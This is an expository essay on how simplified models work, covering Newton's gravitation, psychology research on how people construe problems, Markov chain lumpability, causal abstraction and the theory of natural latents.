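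In Norton's terms, the ellipse had been an approximation, and Newton supplied an idealization, an imaginary solar system in which the ellipse is exactly right. Nobody had a similar idealization for the constructions of Boulliau, Wing or Mercator. This broke the tie in favour of Jeremiah Horrocks, whose method combined the area rule with the 3/2 power rule. A supporter of Boulliau could in principle have reopened the question by finding a different force law that made Boulliau's construction exact, but that is much harder than matching a table of positions.

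Duhem objected that Newton could not have deduced the law of gravitation from Kepler's rules, because the law implies that the rules are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Newton assumed only that the rules hold very nearly, and that the law implies they do.

### Mass and force

All seven methods predict positions without any notion of force, and researchers now ask whether AI models trained on orbits do the same. Newton's three laws of motion relate quantities that nobody can see directly:

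- A body stays at rest, or keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line, unless a force acts on it.
- A force changes a body's motion in proportion to its strength and in its own direction.
- When two bodies act on each other, the forces are equal and opposite.

Force and mass are latent variables, meaning people infer them from observations. They are useful only if people can measure them reliably. Newton measured a force by how far it moves a body from where the body would otherwise have been. In one second, the Moon falls about 1.4 millimetres towards the Earth from the straight line it would have followed. Near the ground, an object falls 4.9 metres in its first second, about 3,600 times as far. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is, and 60² is 3,600, so the same inverse-square force can account for both.

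The figure for objects near the ground came from the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens, who had measured the strength of gravity with ordinary pendulums and with a conical one, whose weight moves in a circle. The results agreed to four significant figures, although only the conical pendulum calculation relies on Newton's first two laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this agreement the strongest evidence for those two laws when the *Principia* came out.

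Mass was a new idea; earlier writers had used weight or bulk. Smeenk and Schliesser note that mass doesn't appear in the first draft of the nine-page paper. Newton's laws let us measure a body's mass by how strongly the body resists acceleration. If the body has a satellite, we can also calculate its mass from the satellite's orbit, since the mass is proportional to the cube of the orbit's radius divided by the square of its period. The orbit of Jupiter's moon Callisto has about 1/413 the radius of Jupiter's orbit around the Sun and about 1/260 the period. Jupiter's mass is therefore about 260²/413³, or a thousandth, of the Sun's.

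We can use that number to estimate how wrong Kepler's idealization is. Jupiter and the Sun both move around their common centre of gravity, and the Sun's distance from it is about a thousandth of the distance between them, or slightly more than the Sun's radius.

### Guessing a law and checking its predictions

Textbooks often describe science as guessing a law, deducing what it predicts and comparing the predictions with observations, which philosophers call the hypothetico-deductive method. If the predictions fail, the scientist has to give up the law or one of the assumptions used with it. But successful predictions don't rule out other laws that predict the same things. Astronomers had this problem in 1680, when more than one law fit their observations.

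Newton's inference from precession works in the opposite direction. The formula for θ covers a range of possible forces, one for each value of n, and only a narrow part of that range fits the observations. The range doesn't include every conceivable theory, but within the inference's assumptions the result is much stronger than a list of successful predictions. Smith calls the hypothetico-deductive view of the evidence for Newtonian gravity "deeply mistaken", referring mainly to the two centuries after 1687, when astronomers looked for a physical cause behind each discrepancy.

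Still, the method produced much of what Newton built on. Galileo guessed that falling bodies accelerate uniformly, deduced the rule of squares and checked it on an inclined plane. A successful prediction persuaded astronomers to adopt the ellipse. Newton relied on a similar check for comets. He used the force he had inferred from the planets to fit a path to the comet of 1680–81, which swung sharply around the Sun. The fit was evidence that the inverse-square force also acts in regions that no known planet crosses.

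## How do people choose a simplified model for the problem in front of them?

Newton's laws apply to pendulums, canoes and planets, so a student who knows them still has to decide which forces to include in a particular exercise, and whether to think about forces at all. Psychologists have studied these choices by giving people physics problems, puzzles, mazes and stories about sport.

### Recognizing a type of problem

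Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they had to sort the problems without working them out.

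The undergraduates and doctoral students both made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students tended to group problems that looked nothing alike but relied on the same principle, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. They also took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

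A block on a ramp shows why the objects in a problem are a poor guide to the model it needs. Suppose that the block starts from rest and slides down a frictionless ramp of height h. Conservation of energy gives its speed at the bottom:

v = √(2gh)

For a ramp one metre high, this is 4.4 metres per second, however steep the ramp is. The time the block takes does depend on the angle θ between the ramp and the ground:

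t = √(2h/g) / sin θ

The slide takes 0.9 seconds at 30 degrees and 2.6 seconds at 10 degrees, so a model must include the slope to predict the time, though not to predict the speed at the bottom. A student who classifies both questions as "inclined planes" has no reason to treat them differently.

In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that varied the objects and the principles separately, including a pair that differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by appearance. He labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student recognized problems about forces but still split them by the objects involved. A professor, who had already spent time thinking about how to solve the problems, sorted all but one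 by the principle the researchers intended.

These samples were small, and later results are less clear-cut. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate". The original set of problems is no longer available, and only seven of them could be obtained for *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016). *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) describes work by Veldhuis in which surface features distinguished experts from novices only when the problems were designed so that their appearance conflicted with the underlying principle. According to *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), advanced novices tend to use both surface features and principles.

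The difference between experts and novices is therefore probably one of degree. It still matters because a person who puts a problem in the wrong category will retrieve the wrong equations. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* lists several other studies with the same contrast and notes that solving a problem often depends on representing it as an expert would.

### Knowing a solution without thinking of it

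People may know the right model and still not think to use it. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A strong ray would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak one would leave the tumour intact. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people found this solution unaided.

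Other participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general divides the army into small groups that arrive along different roads at the same time. About 30% of these participants then solved the tumour problem. After a hint that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

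So nearly half of the readers could apply the story but didn't think to until someone suggested it. Doctors and rays look nothing like generals and roads, and people seem to search their memory largely by appearance, much as the undergraduates sorted physics problems. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that people who compared two stories with the same structure were more likely to transfer the solution. The comparison probably helps people extract a description of the shared structure without soldiers or roads.

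### Value-guided construal

People also simplify situations that are new to them. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed a rule for how someone with limited attention should do this. They call their theory value-guided construal. A construal is the simplified version of a task that a person has in mind while planning.

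A construal consists of some of the cause-effect relations in the task. In a living room, one relation might be that pulling on the coffee table moves it, and another that the couch blocks anyone who backs into it. A person whose construal includes the table but not the couch may trip over the couch when they follow their plan to pull the table across the room.

Suppose that a task has N relations, φ₁ to φ_N. Each one gives probabilities for the next situation, s′, when someone takes action a in situation s. A construal c is any subset of the relations, and multiplying the ones in the subset together gives the simplified task:

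P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over all φᵢ in c

The person works out the best plan for this simplified task, π_c, and carries it out in the real one. The value of the construal is

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is how well the plan does in the real task and |c| is the number of relations the person kept. An omission costs nothing if it leaves the plan unchanged, however badly it misdescribes the room.

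Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which each step subtracts one point, as does each obstacle that a person keeps in mind. For example, a maze might have three obstacles, A, B and C. A blocks the direct route to the goal. The two ways around A seem to take 12 steps on the left and 14 on the right, but B blocks the left route near its end. C is beside the right route but doesn't block it.

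| Obstacles kept | Plan | Result in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight ahead | Stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Left, 12 steps | Stuck at B | Very low |
| A and B | Right, 14 steps | Arrives in 14 steps | −14 − 2 = −16 |
| A, B and C | Right, 14 steps | Arrives in 14 steps | −14 − 3 = −17 |

The best construal contains A and B. The theory allows for some randomness, with the probability of a construal proportional to

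exp(value(c) / α)

For their main predictions, the researchers set α to 0.1, which makes a construal that is one point better than another about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. The chance that a person pays attention to an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. People should therefore notice B, which is far from their route, and ignore C, which they walk right past.

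In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles and a fixed set of walls in the middle. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those that people should notice and those they should ignore, according to the theory, and compared this with a division into high and low awareness. The correlation between the two divisions was 0.52, which is well above chance but leaves a good deal unexplained.

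Another experiment tested memory, because people's reports of their own awareness may be unreliable. It used four mazes with obstacles like B, which mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan ahead. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

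The researchers tested whether people simply remember what catches their eye or what they walk past. They showed the same patterns for the same lengths of time to 88 people who were only waiting for a red dot to appear. Another 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they did not need to plan. What these groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered. The theory also improved the predictions after the researchers allowed for ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route.

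This is good evidence that people concentrate on the obstacles that matter for planning, but it doesn't explain how they identify those obstacles. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by trying every possible construal, or 128 for seven obstacles. They say this method is not meant to describe human thinking, and that how people find or learn good construals is beyond the scope of their work.

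### Building a small model on demand

In the mazes, everything that could matter was on the screen. But someone who wonders which team will win a canoe race has to think of the relevant factors themselves. The rowers' strength probably matters, but so might an injury, an old oar or a bad night's sleep.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people handle such questions by retrieving what seems relevant, building a small mental model out of it, and reasoning only within that model. They call a system that works this way a model synthesis architecture. If τ is the problem, K everything the person knows and K′ the part they retrieve, the hope is that

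P(answer | small model) ≈ P(answer | τ, K′) ≈ P(answer | τ, K)

The second approximation fails if the person leaves out something important. The first fails if they put the pieces together badly.

The researchers built a working version with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024. The system first translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then writes several descriptions of the background, such as "stronger athletes tend to row faster", scores them and keeps the best. Next, it turns that description into a short program that generates imaginary tournaments. It runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported results, and uses the rest to answer the questions.

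Strength and effort are latent variables in these programs, as force and mass are in Newton's laws. If Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in the story's first tug-of-war match, the language model can add a variable for the injury and reduce Kay's pulling strength in later matches by 30%, a figure the model itself supplies.

Wong and colleagues compared the system's judgements with people's in three experiments, using short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. For each story, participants answered eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and the outcomes of new matches.

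- In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that spelled out how strength, effort and results were related.
- In the second, 80 people read stories that named the main factors but left the relations between them to the reader.
- In the third, 20 people judged nine stories about tug-of-war and canoe racing, each with a new detail that another group of 20 had made up, such as an energy drink or a rower's first competition.

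The system generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The researchers also had the same language model answer the questions without building a program, either directly or after reasoning in words. These answers were usually further from people's than the system's were, with the largest difference in the third experiment. In the biathlon stories, the two approaches matched people about equally well.

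The language model on its own seemed to overreact to surprises. Suppose that the stronger of two runners wins 90% of their races, and that Robin has beaten Lane four times and lost once. If the two seemed equally likely to be the stronger at the start, the odds are now

9⁴ / 9 = 729 to 1

in Robin's favour. Wong and colleagues saw cases in which the language model took a single loss as enough to cancel or reverse its view of who was faster. They describe this analysis as tentative. A program avoids the mistake because it has to weigh every result using the same assumptions.

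The comparison doesn't show how newer language models would do, though the researchers expected leading reasoning models to answer the questions better and write better programs. The third experiment was small, and people's answers varied a lot. A close match between answers is also only indirect evidence of how people arrive at them.

The system was better at recombining abstractions from its examples than at inventing new ones. Its examples didn't show how to represent before and after, so it could not interpret a statement such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4." Once the researchers added such an example, it could apply the idea to other events.

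### The frame problem

Value-guided construal and model synthesis both require a person to pick out what is relevant without first checking everything they know. Philosophers call this the frame problem, broadening a term from a 1969 paper in which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe the effects of actions in logic. In the original problem, a program that reasons in logic has to infer what an action leaves unchanged without a separate rule for each thing that stays the same. For example, it has to infer that moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the walls.

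*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* points out that, in value-guided construal, searching for the best simplification takes more work than not simplifying, because working out exactly how good a construal is means testing its plan against the full task. The number of construals also doubles with every object, so a room with 30 objects has more than a billion.

In the same paper's account of how people imagine a falling ball, they add an obstacle only when the ball's path comes near it, which avoids this search. In a maze, the person plans a route as if there were no obstacles, follows it in their mind, adds the first obstacle that gets in the way and plans again. Their construal consists of the obstacles they have run into and not yet forgotten, so they don't have to evaluate any construals.

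This just-in-time account did better than value-guided construal when the researchers who proposed it reanalysed the maze data. In two experiments, participants saw an obstacle only when they moved the mouse over it. The just-in-time account's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. On the memory test, the correlations for the two accounts were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93.

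A new experiment with falling balls separated the two accounts more clearly. The ball would hit some obstacles without changing which of five sections of the floor it landed in. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore these obstacles, whereas in the just-in-time account people add them to their model because the ball hits them. Other obstacles made a large difference to where the ball landed, but it reached them in only about half of the simulated falls. People remembered the first kind better. Their memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the just-in-time predictions and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. Ho and colleagues designed value-guided construal for planning, so this test was less favourable to it. Even so, the result suggests that people keep what they come across while thinking, which is only roughly the same as what affects the outcome.

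The difference can affect what a person misses. In the maze with obstacles A, B and C, suppose both ways around A seem to take 14 steps. The best construal still includes B, because a person who leaves it out may go left and get stuck. In the just-in-time account, people who happen to try the right-hand route first never learn that B is there.

This shortcut works because the scene stays visible and an obstacle affects only what comes near it. Many problems aren't like that. For example, nothing near a child's swing shows whether its amplitude is too large for the small-angle formula. The system built by Wong and colleagues can handle invisible factors, but it relies on a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing to select the relevant ones. The system shows that a machine can learn from examples what tends to be relevant, but it doesn't explain how people learn this.

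Habit is another shortcut. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues added learned habits of attention to value-guided construal. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may watch for ice without thinking about it, while a driver from southern California may not. In one simulation, a driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crossed the first of two icy patches and avoided the second. A driver with a strong habit crossed both and risked sliding into parked cars. The simulation illustrates how a habit could override a sensible construal, but it doesn't show how often this happens to people.

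### Failing to let go of a model

A method that has worked several times can stop people from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In 1942 Abraham Luchins demonstrated it with puzzles about measuring water with three jars. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and the goal is 100 quarts, the solver can fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice:

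B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

The same rule solves the next few puzzles. Then the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 quarts and the goal is 20. The rule still works, but so does A − C, which takes one pour instead of three. Most people who had practised the long rule kept using it, while people who hadn't usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a goal of 25, the long rule gives 42. Only A − C works, and many of the practised solvers couldn't find it.

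Similarly, people who know a tool's usual function often have trouble thinking of another use for it, a difficulty psychologists call functional fixedness. *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* notes that researchers have found it in six-year-olds and in populations that use few tools, and reports a similar effect in chimpanzees.

Sticking to a method can be reasonable. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths argued in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) that people avoid the mental effort of keeping details in mind and of switching from one simplified version of a task to another. A model that included both kinds of effort explained people's good choices, mistakes and reaction times in two online studies with 377 and 294 adults. On this view, someone who keeps using Luchins's long rule makes two unnecessary pours but saves the effort of rethinking the puzzle.

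That explanation works less well for people who are trying to find something better. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave skilled chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a less familiar way that took fewer moves. Many players found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. Similar players found the shorter one when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

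The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, so expertise didn't simply make people more rigid. The players reported that they were still searching, but their reports didn't reliably indicate where they were looking.

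## What must be true of a system for a simplified model of it to work, and would every reasoner find the same one?

People pick simplified models partly by habit and appearance, but whether a model works depends on the system it describes. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which a model can leave out detail and still give the right answer. The conditions depend on whether the user wants to predict what the system will do by itself, predict what it will do after someone changes it, or share the model with somebody who thinks about the system differently.

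### Merging states

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states in steps, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. Coarse-graining a Markov chain means sorting its states into groups and tracking only which group the system is in.

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for doing this without loss in a 1960 textbook. Every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. If p(x, y) is the probability of moving from state x to state y, then for any two states x and x′ in one group, and for any other group G,

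Σ p(x, y) = Σ p(x′, y), adding over every y in G

Mathematicians call a chain that meets this condition lumpable. Someone who knows only the current group can then predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state.

Suppose a customer can be on the street (A), in the back room of a shop (B1) or in the front room (B2). Each minute, a customer leaves the back room by a side door with probability 0.01, or the front room with probability 0.05. The shopkeeper only wants to know how many customers are inside, so she would like to merge the two rooms into one state, B. If both probabilities of leaving the shop were 0.03, she could do so exactly, however customers moved between the rooms. Because they differ, the chain is not lumpable.

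The merged state may still be a good approximation if customers move between the rooms. Suppose new customers are equally likely to enter either room, and each customer has a 0.5 probability of changing rooms each minute. Within a minute or two, the room a customer started in hardly matters, and the chance of leaving is close to the average of the two rooms, 0.03 a minute. The merged model predicts that 4.8% of customers will still be in the shop after 100 minutes, and the full model predicts 5.0%.

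If customers instead change rooms with a probability of only 0.001, 3% of a group who enter together still leave in the first minute, but the people in the front room leave faster. After 100 minutes, almost everyone still in the shop is in the back room, and only about 1% of them leave each minute. The merged model again predicts that 4.8% of the group will remain, but the true figure is 18%. Changing the rate wouldn't fix the model, because the real rate depends on how long ago the customers came in, and a single merged state doesn't record that.

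The merged model always gives an average stay of 33 minutes and a leaving rate of 0.03. The table compares these values with the full model's.

| Chance of changing rooms each minute | Average stay, starting in the back room | Average stay, starting in the front room | Long-run chance of leaving each minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 minutes | 33 minutes | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 38 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.028 |
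| 0.02 | 53 minutes | 29 minutes | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 93 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.011 |

If the shopkeeper can accept a 10% error in the long-run rate, the merged model is good enough when customers change rooms with probability 0.1, because its rate is then 7% too high. When the probability is 0.02, its rate is 38% too high, so that case is outside the model's domain of validity.

A person can drop a detail if its effects on the system fade much faster than the summary changes. Physicists call this a separation of timescales. When customers wander a lot, their first room stops affecting where they are after about a minute, but they stay for half an hour. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, so a small region of gas loses almost all trace of how its molecules were moving long before a warm room cools down. That is why one temperature can stand in for the motions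 of all the molecules in a litre of air.

*Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) calls a grouping approximate if no Markov chain on the groups gives the correct group probabilities at all times. Most useful groupings are probably of this kind, so people need to know how large the error can get. *Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) shows how to calculate an upper bound on the error at every later time from the error over a single step, without running the detailed model for that long.

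### Summaries that survive interventions

The shopkeeper was only predicting what customers would do if nobody interfered. People also use models to decide what to change, and a summary that predicts well can still mislead them about the effects of a change.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with cholesterol. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, while others found less.

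Total cholesterol combines two types, LDL and HDL. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues reported a medical consensus that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each extra unit of LDL adds two points to a patient's risk score and each extra unit of HDL removes one. A diet that adds ten units of LDL raises the score by 20 points, and a diet that adds ten units of HDL lowers it by 10. Both diets raise the total by ten units, so a doctor can't predict the change in risk from the total alone. The same problem would arise if HDL had no effect, since the two types would still affect the heart differently.

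*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that the total includes a third part, VLDL, and examines what it means to set the total directly. If a modeller raises the total but leaves the equations for all three parts unchanged, the parts no longer add up to it. The modeller has to say which part changes, and the effect on the heart depends on which one.

Total cholesterol can help predict who will get heart disease, for example if people with a high total usually have a lot of LDL. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case in which the total and heart disease are correlated, but argues that there may be no adequate causal diagram containing only those two variables. Such a diagram gives wrong answers about interventions whether it shows the total causing heart disease or heart disease causing the total.

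Rubenstein and colleagues turned the requirement into a definition. They describe a system with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of the others and some outside influences. Someone who intervenes on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value. Let τ be the rule that turns a detailed state into a summary, such as adding LDL to HDL, and let ω match each intervention on the details with an intervention on the summary. The summary model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

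τ(outcome of i in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(i) in the summary model

The outcomes are probability distributions, and the equation means that intervening on the details and then summarizing the outcome gives the same distribution as summarizing first and then intervening on the summary. Interventions must also combine in the same way in both models. If someone can make a second change in the detailed model without undoing the first, the same must be true of the matching changes in the summary model.

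For averages, there is a simple condition. Suppose that n causes affect m outcomes, that the effects add up, and that one unit of any cause changes the outcomes by the same total amount, a. Then

average outcome = (an/m) × average cause + average outside influence

Causes can be merged if each has the same total effect, because then it doesn't matter which ones a person changes, only how much their average changes. LDL and HDL have different total effects, so adding them together fails. This condition closely resembles lumpability, in which states can be merged into a group if each has the same total probability of moving to any given other group.

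Whether a summary is exact also depends on which interventions its user has in mind. In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), 99 people vote on a proposal, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A model with just the three group totals gives the right probabilities for any choice of advertisements. But it can't represent what happens if someone persuades one particular voter, because fixing one vote doesn't fix the group's total.

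Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations are too permissive, partly because the modeller is free to choose ω. Suppose two circuits have two lamps each. In one, the second lamp copies the first, and people may switch only the first. In the other, each lamp has its own switch, but people may only switch both lamps together. A modeller can then choose an ω that matches "switch the first lamp" with "switch both lamps", and each circuit counts as an abstraction of the other, although they work differently and neither is simpler.

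To rule this out, Beckers and Halpern use the summary itself to determine which interventions match. An intervention on the details matches one on the summary only if summarizing the detailed states it leaves possible gives exactly the states that the summary intervention leaves possible. Switching the first lamp leaves the second lamp's state open, so it no longer matches switching both. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. In this version, each summary variable stands for a separate cluster of detailed variables, and the model can handle any intervention on the summary.

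Energy shows why people sometimes need a weaker version. Someone can summarize a body's mass m, speed v and height h by its kinetic energy, mv²/2, and its potential energy, mgh. Setting the mass, speed and height together fixes both energies, so the summary works. Setting only the mass to two kilograms changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, so no intervention on the energies alone corresponds to it. The summary works only for a restricted set of interventions, so a description of its domain of validity has to include what people may do to the system as well as the states it may be in.

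Exactness is a demanding requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on Beckers and Halpern's definition to cover such inaccurate models.

### When two reasoners can translate

Lumpability and causal abstraction are ways to test an existing summary. They don't show whether another person studying the same system would arrive at the same summary. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one person's latent variables must be contained in another's.

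They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas in a sealed container. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything they could see in X₁ and X₂, but they use different latent variables to explain what they see. Alice's latent variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

One condition is mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once someone knows Λ:

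P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

All the information that the two parts have in common must go through the mediator, Λ. For example, if a gas has settled down and two regions of it aren't too close together, its temperature is a mediator between them. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about one region from the other, since hot gas in one suggests hot gas in the other. Once they know the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in the other.

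The other condition is redundancy, which requires that anyone can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature also meets this condition to a good approximation, because a thermometer in either region gives the same reading. A person can rarely recover Λ perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow some uncertainty. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

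Many quantities meet only one of the two conditions. Two parents' genes largely explain why their children have similar heights, but nobody can infer those genes from one child's height, so the genes are roughly a mediator but not redundant. A bicycle's colour is redundant across parts of a photograph of it, since any patch of the frame shows the colour, but it doesn't explain everything the patches have in common.

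According to the translation theorem, if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob uses that also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Bob may track much more than Alice, but his variable must contain all the information in hers.

This is because Bob's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so they are independent once its value is fixed. f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), which Alice calculates from them, are then independent too. But these two are always equal, since each is Alice's latent variable. Two independent quantities can be equal every time only if neither varies. Two dice thrown separately, for instance, will eventually show different numbers unless both are stuck on the same one. So fixing the value of Bob's variable also fixes the value of Alice's.

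The converse of the theorem also holds, so only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This is a valid mediator because X₂ tells someone who already knows X₁ nothing more about X₁. For Alice to be sure that Bob can always translate her variable, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

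Small departures from the conditions do only limited damage. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. She thinks that every possible bias is equally likely at the start. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. The general limit on the uncertainty about Alice's variable, for someone who knows Bob's, is

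mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

which here comes to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias can therefore nearly always predict the majority. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

Mass may also be a natural latent. Astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of its moon Callisto or its moon Europa and get the same answer. If nothing else connects the two orbits, someone who knows the mass can learn little more about one orbit from the other. A different theory of gravity would then need latent variables from which one could calculate Jupiter's mass, or it would not fully explain how the two orbits are related. Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists can use such tests to check whether a concept is likely to survive in later theories.

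The ellipse shared by the seven methods of around 1680 also fits this picture, because an astronomer could recover roughly the same ellipse from either early or late observations.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which real people often don't. Bob's latent variables must explain everything the two parts have in common. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. For example, a single roll of a die reveals hardly anything about whether the die is biased, while 500 rolls reveal a good deal. The bias is therefore a good natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls but a poor one between two single rolls.

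Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity that people can work out from either part alone also accounts for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect the latent to be approximate in most interesting cases.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has also argued for a broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that small summaries are enough to predict most of what matters about a system from a distance, and that many kinds of minds, including people and AI systems, will learn to use the same summaries.

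Part of the argument is that most details of a system have no detectable effect far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The motion of each of the cat's hairs has effects too, but they disappear into noise long before they reach the mouse. The same is true for anything else that deals with the cat from a distance. In a gas, chaotic motion soon wipes out almost everything about the starting state except the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. Wentworth regards this as a fact about the gas that would hold for a human, an alien or a machine.

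The theorem adds two reasons to expect different minds to converge. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain how two parts are related, so a mind with limited memory has a reason to use it. It also contains the most information that someone can recover from each part alone, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any single observation. Wentworth and Lorell offer these as intuitions and have not proved that any actual learner will behave this way. As evidence, they point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already narrowed down what a word could mean. They also note that researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks and have successfully combined parts of separately trained networks.

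In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the hypothesis and the mathematics behind it, two years before the translation theorem appeared. They agreed that the universe allows good small summaries, but found that none of the theorems at the time implied that different minds would use the same ones. Wentworth basically agreed that the theory did not yet support several of the main claims, and said he had once claimed too much.

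Some of their objections apply less to the newer translation theorem. For example, earlier results described what information survives over an infinite distance, but people mostly use abstractions at ordinary distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The translation theorem applies to any two parts of the world, however close, and its error limits are explicit.

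Their objection about how minds store information still stands. Some mathematical functions scramble a message easily, but nobody can reverse them in a reasonable time. The scrambled message contains the same information as the original, but that doesn't help someone who wants to read it. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function might be too difficult to calculate. People who want to find human concepts in an AI system need a translation they can carry out.

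The hypothesis also implies that most minds will treat the gear's speed and temperature as separate concepts. The theorem implies only that two natural latents contain the same information, which minds could divide up differently. For example, people can measure both speed and temperature from any small patch of the gear, but they could also measure the sum of the two numbers, or any other mixture.

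The most serious objection is that the result depends on which variables someone starts with. In an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, two particles are always on the same side of a line. Suppose both are about one metre to the left or both are about one metre to the right, with small independent variations. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, then "left or right" is a natural latent, because either position reveals it. But physicists routinely use both this description and another, in which the variables are the midpoint between the particles and the distance from one to the other. The midpoint reveals the side but the distance doesn't, so "left or right" is not a natural latent in these variables.

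A defender can reply that some ways of dividing up the world are better grounded than others. Physical influences travel from place to place, and a person or robot observes one region at a time, so separate regions are a reasonable choice for X₁ and X₂. This seems right for many everyday objects. The right division is less clear for an economy or a language, and Chan, Lang and Jenner note that there is no good general theory of how to find it.

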